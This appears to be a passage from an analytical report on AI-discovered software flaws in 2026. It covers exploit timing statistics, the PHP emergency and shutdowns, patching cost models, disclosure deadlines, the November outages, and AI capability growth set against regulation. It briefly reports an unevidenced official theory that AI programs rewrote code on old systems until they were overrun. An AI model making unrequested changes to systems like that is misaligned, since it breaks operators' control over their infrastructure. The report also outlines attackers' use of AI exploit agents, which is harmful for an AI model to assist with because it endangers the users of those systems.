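Money could help with the work that still needs people. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. The Atlantic Council argues that a strategy of finding and disclosing flaws will probably fail if it ignores whether projects have the means to respond. The slow growth in known patches since May supports that argument.

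### How long attackers take

The time to exploit is the interval from a flaw's disclosure, or the release of its patch, to the flaw's first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Security companies publish averages of this interval, but a falling average does not necessarily mean that users have less time to install patches.

Suppose attackers use two flaws 60 and 5 days before disclosure, and three others 1, 2 and 12 days after it. The mean time from disclosure to attack is −10 days, even though most of the attacks came after disclosure. The median, or middle value, is 1 day. The mean is negative only because of the attack that went unnoticed for two months. Faster patching could not have prevented that attack, because there was no patch yet.

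The average time to exploit also leaves out every flaw that attackers never use. If the same year had 95 other flaws that nobody exploited, the mean would still be −10 days. The omitted group may be large, since VulnCheck counted two exploited flaws among 442. A company therefore cannot treat the average as the time it has to repair an ordinary flaw.

Recent flaws make the average time from disclosure to exploitation look even shorter, because the slower attacks on them haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers use half of all exploited flaws 10 days after disclosure and the other half after 100. At the end of December, the mean will be 55 days for flaws disclosed in January but 10 for those disclosed in November. An annual report can therefore show a steep fall even if attackers' behaviour has not changed.

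On 17 July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber disclosed wp2shell, a pair of flaws that let anyone take over an ordinary website built with recent versions of WordPress. It had found them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026). Searchlight Cyber reports that attackers were using the flaws less than two days after the patch. The company sells early warnings, so it has an interest in stressing the speed, but Wiz, another security company, also found attacks on vulnerable servers.

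It is well established that AI helped discover wp2shell, but not that attackers used it to exploit the flaw. A person without AI can also write an exploit within two days of a detailed analysis being published. To measure how much time AI saves attackers, researchers would need to compare similar flaws exploited with and without it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google found a server containing an attacker's program, exploit_agent, for researching flaws and turning them into exploits. Attackers are clearly trying to speed up this work, though nobody has measured how well they have succeeded.

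### The PHP emergency

PHP is a volunteer-maintained programming language that builds web pages on a server before sending them to a visitor. It runs about 75 per cent of websites whose programming language is identifiable, according to *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI and the security company Calif independently reported two critical flaws in PHP on the same day, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Wiz later found more ways to exploit them.

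Both flaws concern the data that PHP keeps about each visitor's request. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while preparing this data, and its clean-up routine may treat the unfinished part as valid. In the second, PHP keeps using some of the data after releasing the memory that held it, so the next request can pick up what was left behind. An attacker who arranged the right conditions could run commands on the server without a password. Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026) describes a demonstrated attack that worked before any of the website's own code ran.

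The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, according to the Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained*. Calif had access to OpenAI's tools through a programme for repairing web software, which may help explain why the two reports arrived together. If researchers with similar models find the same flaw, an attacker with a comparable model might too. Wiz said advanced models let its team build working exploits for several applications within hours.

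The maintainers kept the reports confidential while they prepared a patch. On Tuesday 20 October the PHP Foundation, which funds PHP's developers, announced that it would release the patch at 14:00 UTC the next day, or earlier if details became public. Details leaked online that Tuesday. On Wednesday, before the patch was out, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, reported "early attacks emerging" and said the company was adding filters as a stopgap. PHP released the patch at about 13:45 UTC.

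The time to exploit in this case depends heavily on whether it is counted from the leak or the patch. The first reported attacks came within about a day of the leak and up to several hours before the patch, so the interval counted from the patch was negative. Even an organisation that installed the patch within a minute of its release would have been exposed to them. During the hours before the release, it could only filter its traffic, disconnect its servers or accept the risk.

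Many organisations disconnected their servers. Geo News' *Critical PHP flaw ‘PHP2Shell' triggers global website shutdowns as fix goes live* (2026) reports most of the closures below. InfoCity's *Из-за критических уязвимостей PHP по всему миру отключают сайты государственных ведомств* (2026) adds the Czech site, and Kiến Thức's *AI phát hiện lỗ hổng đe dọa 70% website toàn cầu* adds the Canadian ones.

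| Place | What went offline | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The digital identity service DigiD and the websites of parliament's lower house, the cybersecurity agency, the Port of Rotterdam and some hospitals | Precaution |
| Finland | Government web services | Precaution |
| Denmark | The national communication platform for schools | Precaution |
| France | Local government websites, including that of the Paris police | Request from the national cybersecurity agency |
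| Belgium | The foreign ministry's websites | Precaution; no recorded attacks on Belgian sites |
| Czech Republic | The government's website | Installation of the patch |
| Canada | Some federal websites | Precaution |

Organisations took all of these services offline as a precaution or for repairs, not because of a known attack. The evidence of attacks came from Cloudflare and the security firm Hadrian, which monitor internet traffic, and not from the organisations that had closed their sites. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had no confirmation of real attacks when it issued its warning. Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, so officials also advised organisations to search their records for signs of them.

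Most of the closures affected websites, and a port can handle ships while its public website is down. The loss of DigiD was more serious because people use it to identify themselves to other services. Those services may have been running normally, but nobody could sign in to them through DigiD. Shutting down one service as a precaution can therefore disrupt others, just as a fault can.

The patch was released quickly, but installing it was difficult. Don Smith of the security company Sophos said organisations first had to find every place where PHP ran, including inside products from other suppliers. Wordfence, which protects WordPress sites, warned that WordPress's automatic updates would not update PHP. That is often the hosting company's job, and a small shop with a website might need a day just to find out who was responsible.

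AI helped researchers find flaws that people had missed for years, and the maintainers had about two months to prepare. Suppliers of the Linux operating system received patches in advance and could have them ready. After the leak, the same kind of model could help an attacker write an exploit in hours. If the flaws had stayed secret for one more day, organisations could have installed the patch without first having to choose between shutting down and staying exposed.

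### Patch now, test first or disconnect

Once a patch is available, an organisation has to decide whether to install it immediately or test it first. Suppose a breach costs 100 and an outage costs 20, in any unit of money. An untested patch has a 5 per cent chance of causing an outage, and three days of testing reduce it to 1 per cent. During the test the old software stays online, with a daily risk r of a breach. The expected costs are:

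Patch now = 0.05 × 20 = 1.0

Test for three days = 3 × r × 100 + 0.01 × 20 = 300r + 0.2

If the breach risk is 1 per cent a day, testing costs 3.2 and the organisation should patch now. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a day, testing costs 0.5 and is the better choice. The two options cost the same when the daily risk is about 0.27 per cent.

The organisation could also take the service offline while it tests. This removes the risk of a breach from the internet but costs something for each day offline, here called d:

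Disconnect and test = 3d + 0.2

| Choice | Breach risk of 1% a day | Breach risk of 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Patch now | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stay online and test for three days | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Disconnect and test, if a day offline costs 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Disconnect and test, if a day offline costs 2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Disconnecting a service is best when the risk of a breach is high and few people will need the service over the next few days, as might be true of a ministry's archive of press releases. Too many people rely on a hospital's appointment system or a payment service to disconnect it, so its operators should patch it at once if attackers are active.

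If the leak raised the breach risk to 5 per cent a day before the PHP patch came out, the expected loss from staying online for a day would be 5 per cent of the loss from a breach. Disconnecting therefore made sense for any service that would lose less than that by closing for the day. This is a good argument for most of the closures in October. The US National Security Agency and Britain's NCSC both advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking their systems offline. The advice set no fixed number of days for testing.

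The answer changes when an outage is very expensive. Suppose the same patch is for a waterworks, where an outage costs 200 instead of 20. Patching immediately would cost 10, while testing for three days at a breach risk of 1 per cent a day would cost 3 + 2, or 5. Testing remains the better choice until the breach risk reaches about 2.7 per cent a day. OT operators can therefore be right to test a patch that an office should install immediately.

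With the original costs and a breach risk of 1 per cent a day, testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than 19 hours and still reduces the outage risk to 1 per cent. An organisation that keeps a copy of its system ready for tests might manage that. Automatic tests, including some written by AI, could ease the trade-off between speed and safety.

A weakness of the calculation is that each organisation counts only its own losses. Suppose 1,000 organisations install the same patch on the same afternoon, and each has a 5 per cent chance of an outage. If the outages depend on local settings, about 50 organisations will fail. If they depend on a fault in the patch itself, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 will fail together. The average is 50 in both cases, but customers who lose their bank can use another only if some banks are still working. Staged rollout reduces this danger but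 leaves some machines exposed for longer. The outages of November 2026 started a dispute about whether hurried patching had caused them.

### Shorter deadlines for publishing flaws

Those who find software flaws have begun to give developers less time before publishing them. Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed people repaired software at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. The PHP reports in August are good evidence against the second assumption.

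The new deadlines in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* apply to flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine compares them with those of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no deadline by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to resolve.

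| Finder | Deadline in late 2026 | Planned deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, flaws under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |

These deadlines set when a developer's flaw will become public, but do not require a bank or a waterworks to install the patch by a certain date. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45 under its earlier policy, so users will also have less time to install the patch before those details are public.

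A shorter deadline for publishing a software flaw reduces the chance that an attacker finds it while it is still secret. If an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it each day, the chance is 36 per cent over 90 days but only 14 per cent over 30. But if the developers have no patch on day 30, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. The shorter deadline is therefore safer only if it makes developers work faster, and volunteers with hundreds of reports waiting may not be able to.

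Anthropic has partly allowed for this. Developers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, and the company is giving maintainers an extra 30 days for serious flaws that have already passed the 90-day deadline. It also says it will agree on timetables with suppliers of software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Agreeing on a timetable is easier for a program that only power stations use than for open-source software that runs in both office servers and pump controllers. An office may be able to install a patch the same day, but once the flaw is public, attackers can also use it against pumps that haven't been patched.

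## November 2026: A week of outages and the dispute over their cause

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages at eight large American organisations interrupted e-mail, flights, bank payments and a classified intelligence network. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack, but some suspected that AI tools had found so many software flaws that organisations were installing patches in a hurry and breaking older systems. There is fairly good evidence that this happened at the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, but the two largest outages had other causes.

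### Eight outages in six days

Most of the dates and stated causes below come from Gulf News' *Microsoft, FAA, and Chase outages highlight vulnerabilities in critical systems* and from an Associated Press report reproduced in Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American air traffic control. A ground stop is an FAA order to keep departing aircraft on the ground.

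| Outage | Duration | Scale | Operator's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 (e-mail and office software), 12–13 November | 23 hours 50 minutes | 7.4 million user reports | Software defect from July, extra traffic and missing servers |
| FAA ground stop, 13 November | 4 hours 21 minutes | 12,462 cancelled flights, not all because of the stop | Data from a newly installed router flooded the network |
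| Workday (payroll and staff records), 13–14 November | Friday evening into Saturday | Some of its 11,500 client organisations | – |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | – | Delayed payments, including some at other banks | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
| United Airlines, 16 November | More than 90 minutes | Departures across the United States | – |
| Apple, 17 November | – | Users of the App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | Internal update |
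| Marriott, 17 November | – | Customers signing in to its website and app | Technical issue |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | Intermittent | Agency staff, who had to stagger their arrivals | Scheduled routine maintenance |

Reports of the ground stop's length range from about four hours to almost five, partly because they use different starting times. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*, the instability began at 15:36 Eastern time, the FAA issued its order at about 15:54, and it reopened the airspace at 20:15.

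The counts of cancelled flights differ more. The FAA counted 12,462 but cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The tracking website FlightAware counted about 9,159 on Friday and more than 3,800 on Saturday (CBS News, *Travelers stranded and thousands of flights canceled after FAA ground stop*), so the FAA's figure probably covers more than Friday.

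Reuters later put the total above 18,000, with 1.5 million passengers disrupted (Hindustan Times, *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says*, 2026). The passenger figure needs caution because the analytics firm Cirium had estimated that more than 1.5 million people were booked on flights due to leave after 16:00 that Friday, and that estimate measures planned travel, not people stranded.

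For Microsoft, the table uses the period of "active impact" the company recorded, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. Engineers watched the backlog of e-mail for another 12 hours before declaring the incident over, so some reports give a longer duration. The figure of 7.4 million reports to the website Downdetector comes from Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. One user can report several times and many never report, so the figure doesn't show how many people were affected.

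### Microsoft's three-month-old defect

Microsoft's failure began in its gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them to services such as e-mail. In July the company sent these servers a fix with a hidden defect. It rolled out the fix worldwide over several weeks, and nothing went wrong for more than three months, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

Under certain loads, the defect made many tasks wait for the same lock, a mechanism that lets only one task at a time use a piece of data. The server then ran out of resources and stopped responding. Newer machines were more vulnerable because they had more processor cores and so ran more tasks at once. Microsoft had tested the fix mostly on weaker machines and with different traffic.

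About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, to the gateway that also handled e-mail. An unrelated problem had already put nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity out of service. A loss of that size means each remaining server has to carry about 16 per cent more traffic. When American demand peaked, servers began to fail and the system redirected their traffic to the rest.

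In less than two hours, the failure cascaded until more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding, which would have left the rest carrying five times their normal load. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains that Microsoft had safeguards between parts of its network that should have contained the failure, but a separate fault stopped them from working.

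Engineers took about three hours, until 19:20 UTC, to establish that the problem was missing servers rather than a surge in traffic, according to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Their usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier, so they had to write a new update. Each server then needed five steps, including two restarts, and servers that came back too early failed again under the load of waiting requests. The engineers first reversed the change on part of the network at 07:20 UTC the next day, 15 hours after the outage began.

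Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes. The Associated Press noted that the company did not immediately say what the July fix was for, so it could conceivably have repaired a security flaw. But Microsoft introduced the change over several weeks, so it is poor evidence for hurried patching and is instead an example of the kind of fault that staged rollout misses.

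### The router in Arkansas

The FAA's failure began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router as part of a move from copper telephone lines to fibre. FAA chief Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December that the technician had tried and failed to install it on 21 October. On 13 November the technician tried again, unaware of a fault in the main fibre line that kept the router from configuring itself properly.

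The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford testified, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. This set off a flood of messages over the backup copper line. The router's multicast setting, which sends the same message to many devices at once, produced about 1,000 connection requests every four to five seconds. The flood overwhelmed older routers across the country and disrupted radar and radio links at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic.

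The FAA halted departures within about 18 minutes, before anyone knew the cause. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Finding the source took much longer, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy complained that L3Harris had been slow to identify the router. The network stabilised only after the company blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which the FAA had identified as a second possible source.

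The parties still disagree about who was at fault:

| Party | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bedford, 1 December | Bad installation and configuration, made worse by a faulty fibre line |
| Duffy, 2 December | The contractor configured the router wrongly, so data looped through the network |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the move to fibre made this worse |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, Juniper | The device worked exactly as the installer had configured it |

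ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Bedford based his account on a preliminary analysis and that the Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. L3Harris says it has requested a software change from the router manufacturer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise replied that it does not make the router (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026).

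None of these explanations involves a security patch. The FAA had recently begun to introduce an AI planning tool called SMART, but its maker and Duffy denied that it played any part. The FAA's network had failed in a similar way without AI in 2009, when a technician from L3Harris's predecessor misconfigured a router, delaying 820 flights.

Other FAA routers may have had the same weakness. Bedford said the FAA had believed that the multicast function was off, according to The Straits Times' *US aviation authority pauses installation of gear tied to messy flight halt*. After the outage, the agency disabled the function on more than 60 other Juniper routers and paused new installations. It plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, of which 69 were operating.

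### The case that patching caused the outages

Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the patching argument most directly. In a statement on 17 November, he said that AI was finding flaws across many systems at unprecedented speed, which pushed organisations to repair them immediately and often all at once. According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, he called his assessment preliminary and did not name the systems.

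Warner said he had spoken to cyber experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA (WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*, 2026), but he did not publish what they told him about any particular patch. He also excluded the ground stop from his explanation, telling a Virginia television station that it came from physical work on fibre lines (WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*).

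Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, made the most specific claim. On 17 November he told Fox Business that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart properly after organisations patched the flaws in the web programming language PHP that led to October's emergency shutdowns. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes the NSA outage as the only recent one that anyone has explicitly and publicly tied to AI.

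Clayton was more guarded before the House Homeland Security Committee the next day, describing the disruptions as "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". When Representative Dan Goldman pressed him on whether internal upgrades had caused the NSA's trouble, Clayton said there was no indication of outside attackers and described how routine maintenance works. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* reports that Goldman accused him of avoiding the question.

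Clayton also told the committee that the rate of patching was increasing. That is compatible with his claim that the outages were separate, since two organisations can run different software and have unrelated faults, yet fail in the same week because the same news led both to start patching. However, "maintenance and technical changes" covers far more than security patches, including changes such as the FAA's new router.

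The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that two anonymous sources went further, telling the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching. It also reports that an anonymous source for another publication, The Record, confirmed Clayton's remarks about PHP. These accounts support the NSA case, but the claim about most of the outages conflicts with what Microsoft and the FAA have since documented.

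Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that applying several patches can lead to outages and that she suspected this had happened at the NSA. She is well placed to judge whether this explanation is realistic, but she was not reporting what the engineers found. In The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026), she also argued that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

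Organisations had more to patch. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that operators often install emergency patches within hours without full testing, and that these patches change basic components that other programs depend on.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin offered a different theory. He said an unnamed contact in the technology industry believed that AI programs were rewriting code on old systems and setting off further changes until the systems were overrun, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses, And Washington Has No Plan* (2026). Under this theory, AI itself would have made the faulty changes, whereas Warner blames people responding to flaws AI had found. Mullin gave no evidence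 from any of the affected systems.

The timing only loosely fits the patching explanation. PHP's maintainers released their patch on 21 October, and organisations that installed it within hours would have found most immediate failures in October. An outage four weeks later could still come from slower work on old or isolated systems, which may be what happened at the NSA. An urgent government warning about a critical flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, came on 17 November, too late to explain the outages of the previous five days.

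### How strong is the evidence in each case?

A link to patching counts as "shown" here if the operator or investigators have documented that a security patch broke the system. It is "plausible" if the system failed soon after a software change or a well-informed official has suggested that a patch was the cause. It is "unsupported" if the documented cause is different or no one has produced evidence for the link.

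| Case | For a link to patching | Against it, or missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Clayton blamed PHP patching and anonymous sources agreed | No technical report; the NSA mentioned only routine maintenance | Plausible, the strongest case |
| Apple | An internal update caused the failure | The purpose of the update is unknown | Plausible |
| JPMorgan Chase | The bank blamed a software bug and Warner spoke to its experts | No sign that a patch introduced the bug | Plausible, but weak |
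| Microsoft | The defect arrived in a fix | Slow rollout in July and three months without trouble | Unsupported |
| FAA | None | A router installation set off the failure | Unsupported |
| Workday, United, Marriott | None | No detailed account of the cause | Unsupported |

No case reaches the highest grade. The NSA's case would come closest if the agency published a short account of which patch it installed and which system failed to restart, but it may never do so because the network is classified.

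The "unsupported" grade is less conclusive for Marriott than for the FAA. Marriott might still turn out to have installed a faulty security patch, but the FAA's router would have needed replacing even if AI had never found a software flaw.

### Why patching at the same time is risky

An organisation can be right to install an urgent patch immediately and still add to a national problem. Organisations normally change their systems at different times, so the resulting failures are spread out. An urgent warning gives them all the same deadline, so failures can happen together even if the patches and software differ. This is a form of common-mode failure, with the warning as the shared trigger.

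Suppose 200 important organisations each make one risky change every 20 weeks, and each change has a 5 per cent chance of causing a notable outage. If their schedules are independent, about ten organisations make a change each week, and the country has an outage every two weeks on average. If a warning leads all 200 to make their changes in the same week, the country can expect ten outages that week.

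The total over 20 weeks is ten either way, and no organisation has taken a greater risk. But ten outages in a week do more harm than ten spread over five months. If a supplier has five repair teams and each outage takes one team a day to repair, half the customers have to wait until the second day. If organisations also skip tests in their hurry, raising the chance of failure to 10 per cent, the number of outages doubles to 20.

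Many simultaneous failures also slow diagnosis, because investigators have to consider whether someone is attacking all the victims. During the November outages, officials spent days checking for an attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked how companies that did not know the cause could already rule out an attack.

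Governments could ask organisations to take turns patching, but those that went later would remain exposed for longer. Suppose the 200 organisations patch in four equal groups, one at the start of each week. The expected number of outages falls from ten in one week to 2.5 a week, but the average organisation waits an extra week and a half. If an unpatched organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of a breach each day, the delay leads to about two breaches. At 1 per cent a day, it leads to about 20, and taking turns seems worse than patching all at once.

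Mullin suggested a milder step, that companies warn customers before taking systems down for large patches. Warnings would give customers time to arrange a substitute and save investigators from treating each planned shutdown as a possible attack, though they would not prevent outages. Warner expects more outages as companies continue to patch quickly, but he thinks systems will be safer in the end.

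### Could it have been a coincidence?

Many people thought the timing was too suspicious to be chance. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account and report by 1 December. T.J. Marlin, the head of Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable". But Clayton told the House committee his gut feeling was that the timing was a coincidence.

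The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur in a fixed period, gives a way to test both views. If notable outages happen at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of n or more in a given week is:

P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

| Average number of outages | 4 or more in a week | 6 or more | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 a week | 6.6% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
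| 3 a week | 35% | 8% | 1.2% |
| 5 a week | 73% | 38% | 13% |

If notable outages average 1.5 a week, about one week in 220 should have six or more. If they average 3 a week, about one week in 12 should, so such a week would not be unusual. There is no agreed average, because it depends on how large an outage must be to count as notable.

The count for the week in November also depends on what is included. The table lists eight cases, and adding the National Weather Service, whose website went down for about an hour on 17 November, according to Protos, makes nine. Counting each bank separately would raise the total further. But Bank of America said its own systems were working normally and that its customers might see delays when dealing with Chase, so that disruption spread from one failure.

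The average and the week's count have to use the same definition of a failure. Protos lists five earlier American infrastructure failures in 2026, or about one every nine weeks. At that rate, the chance of six or more in a week is about 1 in 400 million, but this figure is meaningless because the list covers only the year's memorable failures, while the week's count includes faults as small as Marriott's sign-in trouble. If faults of that size occur five times a week on average, the chance of nine or more in a week is about 7 per cent. News coverage makes the mismatch worse, since editors are more likely to report a minor outage if it happens a few days after a major one.

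People also noticed this week because it was unusual. Even with an average of 1.5 outages a week, the chance that at least one week in a year has six or more is about 21 per cent. The chance is higher if the seven days can start on any day, not just Monday.

Outages may also cluster for ordinary reasons. Many companies avoid changing their systems during the end-of-year holidays, so they may make more changes in the weeks before. That would raise the outage rate in November even if AI played no part, and an annual average would not show the increase.

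A week with six or more outages is about 19 times as likely at an average of 3 a week as at 1.5, so it is some evidence that the rate had risen. Even if such a week were very unlikely to happen by chance, that would not favour any one explanation. Urgent patching, a seasonal rush of upgrades or a hidden attack could each have raised the rate. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures but said that no one could rule it out.

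The operators' maintenance records could provide better evidence of the cause than the dates of the outages. They would show whether systems fail more often after urgent security patches than after ordinary changes, and whether organisations installed more of those patches in the days before 12 November. If most of the affected systems had received no recent patch, the patching explanation would be wrong, however unlikely it was for so many outages to occur in one week by chance.

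## 2025 and 2026: Rules and emergency powers against the pace of AI

Governments usually need years to write a binding rule for critical infrastructure, while the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has, by the best-known measure, doubled every few months. Officials can still act within days, and control room operators within minutes, if a law or plan already gives them the authority. Some leaders of AI companies want to slow AI development so that defences can catch up.

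### How fast task lengths are growing

METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers then fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict a model's chance of success from the length of the task. In a simple form the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

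Here t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by AISI, are close to four months.

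These estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

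AI may also be speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

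### Why 64 times the length is not 64 times the danger

A rule-making process that takes two years spans six doublings of four months. Since 2⁶ is 64, a model that could handle one-hour tasks at the start would have a successor that could handle 64-hour tasks at the end. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where the estimate comes from | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
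| 8 months | AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 times |
| 7 months | METR's first estimate | 11 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 34 times |
| 4 months | Recent estimates for software tasks | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | *METR Time Horizons* | 100 times |

As AI models become able to complete longer tasks, the danger from one kind of attack can grow much faster than task length for a while and then hardly at all. Suppose a damaging attack takes an expert 20 hours, as AISI estimates for its 32-step simulated attack. If b is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed in 4.8 per cent of attempts, and one with a 64-hour horizon in 76 per cent, or 16 times as often. Another 64-fold increase in the horizon would raise the rate only to 99.5 per cent. If b is 2, the first 64-fold increase would raise the rate from 0.25 to 91 per cent, or 365 times as often.

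Defenders can also use the better model, so the figure of 64 measures only how much the technology might change while regulators write a rule about it.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents completed research tasks inside the company on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

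In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such company data to argue that the benchmark trend badly overstates what AI can do. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had expected.

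His argument about the level is strong, but OpenAI's results on longer tasks suggest rapid growth. If b is 1, the horizon rises in proportion to the odds of success (successes per failure). In seven months, those odds rose by a factor of 2.9 for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones, which would mean the horizon doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months. Both findings can be right if agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. An attacker can use such an agent by retrying after each failure, but a grid operator needs the right answer the first time.

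### Rules that take two to seven years

Several recent rules relate directly to the failures described so far. The dates below run from each rule's first formal proposal to the day its main duty begins.

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Duty begins | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | About 6½ years |
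| EU Cyber Resilience Act, 24-hour reports of exploited flaws | September 2022 | October 2024 | September 2026 | 4 years |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, oversight of banks' technology suppliers | September 2020 | December 2022 | January 2025 | About 4¼ years |
| UK rules for critical suppliers to finance | July 2022 | November 2024 | January 2025 | About 2½ years |
| North American standard CIP-015-1, monitoring inside grid control networks | January 2022 | June 2025 | October 2028 for control centres | About 6¾ years |

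The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water or gas, among other uses. Companies that supply such AI will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were not ready.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines once it applies. A manufacturer that learns of attackers using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and report in full within 14 days of having a fix. However, the duty begins only after an attack, and the first reported attacks on PHP came within about a day of the leak in October. A report made on time may therefore help other organisations, but it will come too late for the first victims.

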